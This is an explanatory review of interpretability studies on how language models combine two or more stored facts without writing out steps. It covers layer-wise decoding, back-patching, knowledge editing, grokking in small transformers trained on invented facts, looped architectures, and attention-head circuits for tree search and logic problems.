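| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

On average, the bridge entity appeared before the answer in every model. In four of the six, it appeared later for incorrect answers than for correct ones, though the difference was tiny in LLaMA 2 7B. These averages leave out many questions, because Patchscopes found the bridge entity at "Imagine" for only 46 to 75% of the correctly answered ones.

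### Failures that a second pass repairs

Biran and colleagues proposed that many failures occur because the second step begins too late. Suppose a model stores the fact about Lennon's wife in layers 8 to 12, but information about Lennon reaches the last token only at layer 15. The remaining layers don't contain the fact, so the model can't use it.

They tested this with back-patching, in which they saved the residual stream at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved vector at the same position in an earlier layer. In the example, copying the vector from layer 15 to layer 6 would send the representation of Lennon through layers 8 to 12. Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. In LLaMA 3 8B, patching at the last token repaired 47%.

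The inserted vector comes from the same prompt, so it adds no information that the model had not already computed. The repairs are therefore good evidence that some failures occur because the right information is in the wrong layer. The percentages are based on a lenient standard, though. A failure counts as repaired if *any* pair of layers produces the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, so some repairs may be accidental. Back-patching also gives the model more computation, which could help in other ways. Biran and colleagues don't propose it as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

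*Back Attention* (2025) partly supports the explanation. On failed questions, the model it studied extracted features of the bridge entity only around layer 28, leaving layers 28 to 31 for the second step. Those layers made the right answer more likely, but they strengthened the bridge entity even more, so the model gave the bridge entity as its answer.

### How researchers exclude shortcuts

These measurements provide little evidence about two-step reasoning if the model can produce the answer by association. Biran and colleagues therefore removed questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing. For example, the full prompt might be "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" when given only "The spouse of the performer is" may be guessing a famous spouse, and one that gives the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is" may have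 linked the song directly to her.

A model might have memorized an answer that it gives only to the complete question, so Yang and colleagues also examined training text when they built a later test set, SOCRATES. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers searched 4.8 billion public documents instead. They discarded every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. They also dropped names that make the bridge entity easy to guess, such as the University of Washington for the United States. During testing, they excluded questions that a model could answer without the identifying details. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the intermediate step.

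The remaining 7,232 questions were hard for the 41 models tested. Among questions for which GPT-4o knew both facts, it got 7.6% right without written steps and 92.8% with them. Its score without written steps depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. It got 84.5% right when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed nearly the same gap. Year questions make up 96% of the set, so the low overall score mainly reflects them. The high score for countries comes from at most 166 questions.

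The models scored about three times as high on similar questions without these precautions, so much of their apparent success on ordinary multi-hop questions may come from shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B and found country bridges more often than year bridges, which fits the difference in accuracy.

For one open model, OLMo 7B, the entire training sequence is public, so the researchers could rule out with certainty that the two names had appeared together in training. At some point in training, the model knew both facts for 110 questions that it was unlikely to be guessing, and it combined them in 13. In 12 of those, it learned the separate facts before it began to answer the two-hop question. The number is small, but a direct association between the two names cannot explain it. The models in this study date from 2024, and newer commercial models have done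 far better on two-hop questions whose intermediate answer is a number, as the Gemini 3 Pro result in the first section shows.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

If each step has its own block of layers, as Biran and colleagues suggest, the intermediate answers to longer questions should appear in order across the layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MQuAKE, an existing data set built to study edited facts. It has questions of two to four steps in several wordings and lists the correct intermediate answers.

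The researchers used only questions for which a model correctly answered the full question and recalled every separate fact. For Llama 3 8B, that left 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions. They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the starting entity's name and at the last token of the question, then recorded the first layer at which each entity appeared.

The table shows the average layer at which Patchscopes found the first bridge entity at the starting entity's name and the answer at the end of the question. In the filtered columns, Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of Patchscopes outputs most similar to each question. The last column gives the share of questions on which the answer appeared in an earlier layer than the bridge entity, counting only questions where Patchscopes found both.

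| Hops | First bridge | Answer | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 70% |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, as expected, but on four-hop questions the order reversed. If the answer is already present at layer 4 and the first bridge entity doesn't appear until layer 5 or 6, the model can't have derived the answer from that entity.

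Liu and colleagues say that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true on average, but more than a third of individual two-hop questions were inverted. In three of the six models Biran and colleagues studied, the answer also appeared at the last token earlier, on average, than the bridge entity did there. This is still compatible with two ordered steps, because a model could have read the bridge entity from an earlier position.

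### Recall first, select later

Liu and colleagues propose that early MLP layers recall many facts that fit the text so far, including some from later hops, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the ones relevant to the answer. Recall happens at every token, so the words at the end of a question can bring up likely answers before the model has identified all the bridge entities.

They express this as a sum over the routes π by which a model might reach the answer e to a prompt x:

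P(e | x) = Σ P(π | x) · P(e | π, x)

A model can answer a multi-hop question one hop at a time or recall the answer directly. The first route's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps. As a hypothetical example, suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time and direct recall succeeds 50% of the time, however long the question is. The hop-by-hop route then works for 64% of two-hop questions but only 41% of four-hop ones, so direct recall is worse on two hops and better on four. Direct recall could therefore matter more as questions get longer. In this account, an ordered circuit is just the most likely route on short questions, and a shortcut is a case where direct recall determines the answer.

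To test whether early recall affects the output, Liu and colleagues added noise to the starting entity's representation in a separate run. They then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In the older GPT-J-6B, early activations at the last few tokens had larger effects than activations at the starting entity, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3, early activations at the last few tokens had much weaker effects than those at the starting entity. Attention in deep layers at the last token mattered more as the number of hops grew, as expected if selection happens in late layers.

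### Decodable early, but perhaps not used

These causal tests don't match the decoding results very well. Llama 3 is the model in which the answer to four-hop questions appears before the first bridge entity, but changing its early activations at the end of the question has little effect. In GPT-J the early activations matter more, yet on average the answer never appears before the first bridge entity. Adding noise to the starting entity also shows only that information about it reaches the end of the question early, not whether that information is the answer.

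Early decoding is also noisy. An activation from a shallow layer may carry so little information that the model continues the second prompt with something common, such as a country or a city, and many MQuAKE answers are of this kind. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such chance matches can make an entity seem to appear too early, which is why they filtered the outputs. Recording the *first* layer with a match increases this risk, because a single false positive in an early layer is enough to cause the error.

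On three-hop questions, filtering raised the answer's average layer at the last token from 4.6 to 7.4. On four-hop questions, a second filter, applied to the whole data set at once, shrank the gap between the bridge and the answer to 0.2 layers. The order stayed inverted under both filters, so noise may not be the whole explanation. Still, an average difference of less than one layer is weak evidence against ordered steps. A more convincing test would replace the early answer with a different one and check whether the output changed to match.

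Back-patching does not settle the matter either, because both accounts predict that it should help. Liu and colleagues argue that it works by strengthening early recall, while Biran and colleagues think it lets the second step start in time.

### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a trained model, offers another way to test for separate steps. Changing one fact should change a multi-hop answer if the model computes it from two facts, but not if the model has stored the answer directly. According to Pan and colleagues, Ju and colleagues found in 2024 that when an edit fails to change the answer, the cause is often neurons that link the first entity directly to the last.

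Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, tested several editing methods on 3,000 cases from MQuAKE. These are their results for GPT-2 XL:

| Method | What it does | Edited fact recalled | Multi-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Changes the weights of one MLP layer | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| LoRA | Trains small adjustments throughout the model | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| CaKE | Also trains on practice questions that use the new fact | 76.7% | 40.5% |
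| MCircKE | Trains adjustments only within a circuit | 73.9% | 49.0% |

Zhao and colleagues' method, MCircKE, chains the original facts into a multi-hop question, ranks the network's edges with EAP-IG, and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. It then trains the model on the new fact, adjusting only the components in that circuit.

They argue that other methods edit the place where a fact is stored but not the connections that carry it to the next step. In GPT-2 Large, they found that some attention heads mainly helped recover the bridge entity, others mainly helped with the final answer, and many did both. The first kind tended to be in earlier layers. On 1,000 cases, editing only the MLP layers gave 26.0% on multi-hop questions, compared with 39.3% for editing the whole network and 67.7% for editing the circuit.

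The circuit contains parts that matter for these questions. However, MCircKE finds the circuit using the original version of the question it is later tested on. Someone who edits a fact in practice will not know all the questions that depend on it.

### Which layer should hold the new fact

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used editing to test the idea that the steps happen in different layers. They wrote the same fact into different layers of GPT-J with ROME. This method changes an MLP weight matrix W so that

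(W + ΔW) · k = v

where k is the layer's activation for the subject of the fact and v is a vector that leads to the new answer. One edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world, and the two-hop question asks which country the tallest building is in. The percentages below are correct answers.

| Edited layer | First fact edited: recall | First fact edited: two-hop | Second fact edited: recall | Second fact edited: two-hop |
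|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

Edits to the first fact worked best in early layers, but that alone proves little because late edits also made the model worse at recalling the fact itself. Edits to the second fact are more informative. Moving them from layer 5 to layer 20 cut recall of that fact by almost two-thirds but more than doubled two-hop accuracy, as we would expect if the second lookup happens later than the first.

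Putting copies of the fact in six layers, rather than in layer 5 alone, raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. It also damaged the model, whose score on a separate test of whether related facts stayed unchanged fell from 76.3 to 17.0.

### A fact the model can state but not use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that the second step still works after an edit but receives the old bridge entity. If someone edits a model to make Lena Hart a citizen of Japan, the model can output "Japan" when asked for her country. But the phrase "the country Lena Hart is a citizen of" still produces a representation of her old country in the middle layers, so the model names the old country's head of state. If Shi is right, the missing connections that Zhao and colleagues describe may not be the main problem.

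Shi tested this on 213 two-hop questions in which the new fact supplied the bridge entity. He ran the unedited model on "This is about" followed by the new country and saved its representation of the country's name. He then inserted that representation into the edited model, replacing the one at the end of the phrase that describes the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Results were similar in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, with smaller gains.

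This experiment is a swap with a control, so it is better evidence than decoding alone that open models use a bridge entity. It also supports a limit on how late the second step can begin. In unedited Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, inserting the right entity worked in layers 2 to 10 but failed in late layers. The experiment covers only two-hop questions, so it doesn't test Liu and colleagues' claim about longer ones.

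It also shows that a decoder can miss a bridge entity that the model uses. Qwen2.5-7B answered about half of the two-hop questions from its original knowledge. But in a separate check on 1,302 facts it had learned, the logit lens ranked the unstated entity among the top ten tokens for at most 0.1% of the facts in layers 8 to 26.

Shi's own method trains the model to produce the same representation for the descriptive phrase as for the new entity's name. With it, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the 213 questions correctly, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 27% after CaKE. The unedited model, tested on its original facts, answered 54% correctly.

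Shi also points out a problem with MQuAKE scores. In 241 of his 300 two-hop test questions for Qwen, the edited fact came last, so its new object was the answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, the three models got 81 to 89% of such questions right, because fine-tuning trains them to output that answer. The main scores in Zhao and colleagues' study combine these questions with ones where the edited fact comes earlier, so they don't show how often a model used a new fact as an intermediate step.

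ROME has the opposite weakness. It ties the new fact to the activation for the subject's name, but a two-hop question never names the subject of the second fact. This may be why He and colleagues' edits to the second fact rarely worked. Shi found the same pattern with AlphaEdit, a related method, with accuracy of only 2 to 12% when the subject of the edited fact was the unstated bridge entity.

Training a model on a fact by itself may therefore not teach it to use that fact in a second step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using small transformers trained from scratch. The upper layers of these models learned to output such facts but not to reason from the bridge entity.

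## Small transformers trained on invented facts and trees

Researchers can rarely rule out that a pretrained model's training text contained the answer to a two-hop question. If they train a small transformer from scratch on invented facts, they control every training example and can be sure that a particular combination of facts was left out. They also assign the facts at random, so the model gains little by guessing common answers.

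These experiments are less realistic than the training of a large language model. Each entity and each relation is usually a single token, and a fact consists of three tokens with no grammar. The models train on the same facts hundreds or thousands of times. Two-hop questions are also unusually common. Several of the studies below use 7.2 two-hop questions for every fact that appears in such questions. Zhang and colleagues, whose result ended the previous section, cite an estimate of about 0.5 for a data set drawn from Wikipedia. Experiments on small models can therefore show which circuits training can produce, and under what conditions, but a large language model may work differently.

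### Combining facts long after memorising them

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts per entity, or 40,000 in all. During training, the model saw every fact individually, along with two-hop questions, each of which gives an entity and two relations and asks for the entity at the end of the chain. The researchers built these questions from only 95% of the facts (the practised facts). The model never saw the other 5% (the isolated facts) in combination.

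The model had eight layers and the same design as GPT-2. After about 14,000 training steps it answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had not exceeded 9.2%. Raising that accuracy to almost 100% took about 50 times as many steps as fitting the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and first saw it in small arithmetic tasks. On combinations of isolated facts, the model's accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

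Wang, Yue and colleagues traced the circuit with the logit lens and activation patching. In the finished model, the layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact and store the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. The later layers combine the bridge entity with the second relation to find the answer. Replacing the bridge entity's activation in layer 5 seldom changed the answer early in grokking, but did so far more often by the end. The logit lens could detect the bridge entity throughout, so for a long time the model represented it but made little use of it.

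They explain the shift by counting what each solution has to store. A model that memorises must store 40,000 facts and the answers to 273,600 training questions, or 313,600 items. A model that combines facts needs one copy of each fact in the lower layers and at most one more in the upper layers, or 80,000 items. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay pulls the weights towards zero throughout training, which favours the solution that stores less. In line with this explanation, generalisation came earlier with stronger weight decay, and also with more two-hop questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. A larger data set with the same ratio of questions to facts did not have this effect.

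The same account explains the failure on isolated facts. Training pushes the model to store a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if some question uses that fact as its second step. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports the idea of two copies with a different measurement. It estimates how much information models of various sizes can hold, and finds that a transformer must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions without written steps, but not when it writes out the steps.

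### Comparing two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues also tested a task that needs two facts but does not chain them. Each of 1,000 entities had values for 20 attributes, such as age, and the model had to compare two entities, for example by judging which was younger. Again it generalised only long after it had memorised the training data, but this time it also succeeded with isolated facts.

The circuit for comparison looks up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, each at the position of its own entity, and compares them in the upper layers. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the model needs only one copy of each fact. The model could use isolated facts in a comparison but not as the second step of a chain, so it is unlikely that it had simply learned them badly.

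In a harder version, the researchers left some of the ages out of training and supplied only a sample of comparisons with entities whose ages were included. The model answered 99.3% of the test questions correctly. It also inferred most of the missing ages, although it was never trained to produce them.

### Which of the two facts causes the failure

When both facts in a question are isolated, a failure doesn't show which of them is responsible. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, therefore added questions that combine one practised fact with one isolated fact. Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same design with 40,000 facts and an eight-layer model trained for 3.5 million steps. The table shows their results.

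| First fact | Second fact | Test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 3,000 | Perfect accuracy, after a delay |
| Isolated | Practised | 3,000 | More than 80%, after a longer delay |
| Practised | Isolated | 3,000 | Almost zero throughout |
| Isolated | Isolated | 1,987 | Almost zero throughout |

The model fails whenever the second fact is isolated. Ye and colleagues had found a more specific requirement, that the model must practise using the fact as the second step. They took a few practised facts and removed every training question that used them as the second step, but kept the questions that used them as the first. The model then failed on new questions that needed these facts second, and its performance on other questions did not change.

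Ye and colleagues also tested their eight-layer model by swapping activations between questions. They took the activation that should contain the bridge entity from one question and inserted it into another with a different bridge and second relation. They counted a success only if the model gave the answer for the inserted bridge entity and the receiving question's second relation. The swap worked mainly in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation. It almost never worked while the model was still memorising, even though the logit lens could already decode the bridge entity from practised facts 92.1% of the time.

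They conclude that being able to decode an entity is weak evidence that the model can reason with it. Part of their support for this is weaker than they suggest. They report no significant difference in decoding between practised and isolated facts at the stage when the model could use only practised ones. But with the plain logit lens, the decoding rates were 98.8% for practised facts and 81.3% for isolated ones. The gap nearly vanished only when they inserted the activation into another question and let the remaining layers process it before decoding.

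### One entity, one representation

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why an isolated fact can serve as the first step but not as the second. Using the logit lens, they saw that the bridge entity had a high probability at the first relation by layer 5. In later layers, the answer began to emerge at the second relation. They therefore took the layer 5 activation at the first relation as the model's representation of the bridge entity.

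For the later layers to use this representation, it should be the same whichever fact it comes from. Suppose the training data include "Mira's teacher is Oren" and "Tavi's brother is Oren". If the model forms similar representations of Oren from "Mira's teacher" and "Tavi's brother", it could use the one from "Tavi's brother" to answer where Mira's teacher was born.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by patching. In a two-hop question the model had seen in training, they replaced the layer-5 representation of the bridge entity with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. The answer might already have been present at the second relation, so they also replaced the activation there with one from a question with a different answer. As a control, they replaced the bridge entity's representation with random noise, which lowered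 accuracy.

Early in training the patch rarely worked. The success rate of replacements from practised facts rose at about the same time as accuracy on new combinations of practised facts. The success rate of replacements from isolated facts rose later, together with accuracy on questions whose first fact is isolated. The patching shows that representations of the same entity become interchangeable. The timing makes it plausible that this change *causes* the model to generalise, but the patching does not show this directly.

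### Why a model can know a fact and fail to use it

Suppose "Oren's birthplace is Velta" is an isolated fact that the model has seen many times as the three tokens "Oren", "birthplace" and "Velta". When the model reaches "birthplace", "Oren" is already in the prompt, so the lower layers can look up Velta immediately. They have retrieved the answer by layer 5. Layers 6 to 8 only have to convert it into an output, so training on this fact never requires those layers to look anything up.

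The two-hop question consists of the tokens Mira, teacher, birthplace. The model needs all of its lower layers to identify Mira's teacher as Oren, which leaves only layers 6 to 8 to look up Oren's birthplace. Those layers have learned to output "Velta" once another part of the model has retrieved it, but they have not learned the fact that Oren was born there.

If a training question had asked for the birthplace of, say, Tavi's brother, layers 6 to 8 would have had to learn the fact themselves, and the model could then also have answered the question about Mira.

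Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation in three ways. First, they used a single matrix to predict the final layer's activation from layer 5's. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only convert a finished answer, but much less accurate for two-hop questions.

Next they blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. With a single fact, stopping the relation from attending to the entity had little effect. With a two-hop question, stopping the second relation from attending to the first reduced accuracy to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence than the matrix, because it shows where the model's accuracy depends on the information.

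Finally, they trained the upper layers to do the missing lookup. They gave the layer-5 representations of Oren and "birthplace" directly to layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce Velta. They did this for all the isolated facts without showing the model any new two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially on both groups of questions that the model had previously failed. The upper layers could therefore learn the lookup, but ordinary training had not required it.

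### Running the same layers twice

A simpler fix is to give the lower and upper layers the same weights. The model then has four distinct layers and runs them twice. What it learns about Oren's birthplace is available on both passes, so it needs no second copy. Wang, Yue and colleagues had tried this in 2024 and found that their model learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than practised ones.

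In Zhang and colleagues' main results, the looped model scored 97% when only the second fact was isolated and 84% when both were. An appendix gives a lower figure for two isolated facts, about 60%. A looped model they trained on sentences about real people and the things connected with them, from the Wikidata5M database, scored 79% and 66% on the same two groups.

Looping works only if the representation of Oren at the end of the first pass resembles the one the layers receive when the prompt names Oren. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's representation in layer 5 with the same entity's representation in layer 1 when the prompt named it. The cosine similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and very close to zero in the ordinary one.

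Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, obtained similar results with four layers. With one pass through the layers, the model never learned to combine two isolated facts, and neither did an ordinary eight-layer model. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes after about 2,000. Looped models could also answer questions with more hops than any in their training if they ran more passes, but too many passes made the predictions worse, which limits how many hops they can handle. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the amount of training data ordinary transformers need grows exponentially with the number of hops.

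Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, set a harder test using two separate sets of 500 entities with the same relations. They trained their looped model on two-hop questions about only one set. It scored 71.1% on new questions about that set and 8.3% on questions about the other. In both cases, the logit lens showed a probability of almost 1 for the correct bridge entity after the first pass, so the model had nearly always completed the first step.

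The problem was the format of the bridge entity's representation after the first pass, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's embedding, the vector that the model receives when a prompt names the entity. Without retraining the model, Fu and colleagues decoded the most likely entity after the first pass and blended its embedding into the representation. Accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9% when the embedding made up a tenth of the blend, and accuracy on both sets approached 100% when it made up about half. Their proposed architecture, DiscoLoop, does this blending after every pass.

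The separation between the two sets may not be the only reason Fu and colleagues' looped model did so much worse than the others. They trained it on 2 two-hop questions per practised fact instead of 7.2, and Wang, Yue and colleagues had shown that this ratio matters a lot.

### Fine-tuning large models on separate facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans looked for the same failure in models of practical size. They published the study as *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024) and later revised it as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, with and without written steps. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

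On those 243 chains, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and usually answered the two-hop question when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four performed at chance. In Llama and Qwen, where the researchers could measure answer probabilities, the correct answer was no more probable than a random answer from the test set.

Balesni and colleagues considered whether the models had stored the second fact in earlier layers than the first. If this were the only problem, about half the chains should have worked by chance. They also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the middle ones, but accuracy did not improve. Training a middle layer to represent the bridge entity did not help either, because the model learned to do so only for the chains it was trained on.

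The revised version also reports a success. The researchers trained Llama on only the first fact, for instance that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on its earlier training for the second, such as who created Scala. Across 63 kinds of question, Llama answered about 20% correctly without written steps. It could recall more than 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it could recall. Its correct answers can't come from a stored link between an invented person and Scala's creator, because no such link existed in training.

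These results match those from the small models. Two invented facts from one of the 243 chains are both isolated, and ordinary small transformers also fail to combine two isolated facts. A real fact about Scala may well have been used as a second step somewhere in the pretraining text, which would make it a practised fact. Nobody has checked this for Llama, and Balesni and colleagues don't explain the difference. They suggest that invented chains fail because fine-tuning teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, and this representation may not work as the input to another lookup. Fu and colleagues later found this kind of mismatch in their looped model.

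The training data may also have encouraged memorising. The 450 demonstrated chains contain 900 facts and 450 two-hop questions, or 0.5 questions per fact, which Balesni and colleagues acknowledge may be too low. Natural text may have the same problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, Abramov and colleagues added facts to a real data set until the ratio rose from about 0.5 to 6.25. A transformer then learned to answer questions about new combinations of practised facts, but still not of isolated ones.

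Llama could also combine invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Training on both facts in one document may have let it associate Russ directly with Showing. When both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve anything from its weights, and attention can move information between them.

### Finding a path through a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a model whose prompt contains all the facts it needs. The prompt lists the connections of a tree with 16 nodes, then names a goal and the root, the node at the top. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. The model has six layers, each with a single attention head, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it produced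 the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. There are far too many possible trees for it to have memorised them.

Take a smaller tree in which A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, C leads to G, and E leads to F. The root is A and the goal is F. At A, the model has to choose between B and C, and nothing about either node shows which one leads to F. Working upward from F is easier, because every node has only one parent. The model does this in a single forward pass:

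| Layer | Connection the head finds | Node it adds at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; it copies the goal | F |
| 2 | E → F | E |
| 3 | B → E | B |

B is a child of A, so B is the next step. The model then repeats the search from its new position to choose E, and so on.

For each connection in the list, the first layer also copies the parent's name to the child's position, much as a previous-token head does. Each later head attends to the position where the current node is the child and copies the parent from there. Brinkmann and colleagues call these later heads deduction heads. They resemble induction heads in reverse, because they retrieve what came before a token instead of what came after it.

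To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept almost all of its performance. A limit of five steps is expected, since the first of the six layers prepares the connections and each of the others climbs one level.

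For longer paths, the model searches from several places at once. It uses positions whose contents it doesn't need later, such as those of commas, as working memory. Suppose the path runs from A through B, C, D, E, F and G to H. By layer 4, the search at the last position has climbed from H to E. In the same layers, a search at another position may have climbed from E to B. The last two layers can then join the two stretches at E, giving the model a path from B to H. The model picks most of the extra starting points before it has read the goal, so some are useless.

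Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of these extra positions after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps and very little on five-step paths, but it clearly worsened performance on longer ones. On those longer paths, the model relies on the stored stretches and also on its last two heads, which favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This is a reasonable guess when the goal is far away, because a node without children can't lead to it.

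The researchers analysed only prompts that list the connections from the bottom of the tree upward, although the model had trained on shuffled lists. They also gave each node one token as a parent and another as a child, which natural language doesn't do. They don't claim that large language models search trees this way.

The depth limit applies to a single forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that shallow transformers can learn the same task if they can write out their steps. They first list the path from the goal up to the root, then reverse it.

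## Logic problems and abstract rules in several language models

Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-searching model found every fact it needed in the prompt, but it was trained only on tree search. General-purpose language models can also be given prompts that state a rule, or show one by example, and require the model to apply it to new letters or words. A model can't answer such a prompt from a stored association like the one between Dallas and Austin. But every problem in these experiments has the same form, so a model might exploit that form without applying the rule.

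### Two rules and three facts

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, wrote short logic problems with randomly chosen letters. A problem of their type reads:

- Rules: K or M implies P. R implies T.
- Facts: K is false. M is true. R is true.
- Question: what is the truth value of P?

The prompt begins with four or six solved problems that show the model how to answer with the shortest proof, which here is "M is true. K or M implies P; P True." The researchers studied only the first token of the proof, "M", because the model has to choose it before writing any of the proof. To do so, it must find the rule about P, check K and M, and ignore R. Mistral-7B wrote a correct proof for about 70% of these "or" problems and Gemma-2-9B for about 83%, and whenever either model failed, its first token was wrong.

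A model could do well by naming any true variable. To prevent this, Hong and colleagues always made the condition of the simpler rule (here R) true, so each problem contains a true fact that belongs to the wrong rule.

### One problem, step by step

The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model predicts the first token of its answer at the colon. Changing the question from P to T changes the correct first token from "M" to "R". The researchers copied activations from the run with the changed question into the original run, one attention head at a time, and looked for heads that pushed the answer towards "R". In Gemma-2-9B they settled on 13 heads in four groups.

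1. At the "P" in the question, rule-locating heads attend to the place where P appears in the rules. Head 19.11 gives it more than 85% of its attention on average. (These percentages leave out attention to the solved problems.)
2. At the colon, mover heads attend to the "P" in the question and copy what the first group stored there. Head 23.6 gives this position about half of its attention, some five times as much as any other.
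3. Also at the colon, fact-processing heads attend to the facts that the rule needs. Head 26.12 gives about 60% of its attention to "M is true".
4. Decision heads attend to the letter "M" itself, which the model then outputs. When the model is right, head 30.9 gives the correct letter about 80% of its attention.

Nearly all of this happens after the model has processed the question, a pattern Hong and colleagues call lazy reasoning. The MLP layers had little effect, apart from the first.

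### Testing the steps separately

Changing the question affects all four steps, so the researchers also changed other parts of the prompt. Reversing the order of the two rules does not change the answer. But if rule-locating heads find the rule by matching their queries to keys in the rules, substituting keys from the reversed prompt should make them attend to the wrong rule. In Gemma-2-9B, the keys with the largest effect belonged to four heads, three of which were already in the rule-locating group.

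Swapping the mover heads' values changed the answer, while swapping their queries or keys had little effect. This is the expected result if these heads always attend to the same place and pass on whatever information is there.

To test the last two steps, they swapped the truth values of K and M, so that the answer became "K". In Mistral-7B, only one set of keys in the facts had a clear effect, and two of the heads it belonged to were fact-processing heads. The decision heads' keys in the facts hardly mattered, but their queries at the colon did. The decision heads therefore seem to depend on earlier heads for information about which variable is true. The result for Gemma-2-9B was less clean, since some of the keys that mattered belonged to heads outside the circuit.

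Finally, the researchers ran the model on the original question but fixed every head outside the circuit at its value from the changed question. In the table, 1 means that the correct token keeps its normal lead, and −1 means that the changed question's answer leads by the same amount.

| Heads that respond to the real question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| The whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.98 |
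| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but the mover heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Every group is needed. However, the test let the MLP layers change, and the fixed heads still carried everything the two prompts have in common, including the rules and facts. The test therefore shows that a few heads transmit the effect of the question, but not that they could solve the problem alone.

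### How the three models compare

Hong and colleagues found the same four groups in Gemma-2-27B and describe the three circuits as "analogous but not identical". The fact-processing heads in the 9B model mostly affect the output through the decision heads, but several in the 27B model affect it directly, so more of the processing happens in parallel. The two smaller models reuse their rule-locating and decision heads when they write out the rule in the next part of the proof.

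The 27B model also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". If the rule in the example were "K and M implies P", one false condition would be enough to determine the answer, and the shortest proof would begin "K is false", so changing one word changes the first token from "M" to "K". Copying the output of these heads between two such prompts strongly affected the answer.

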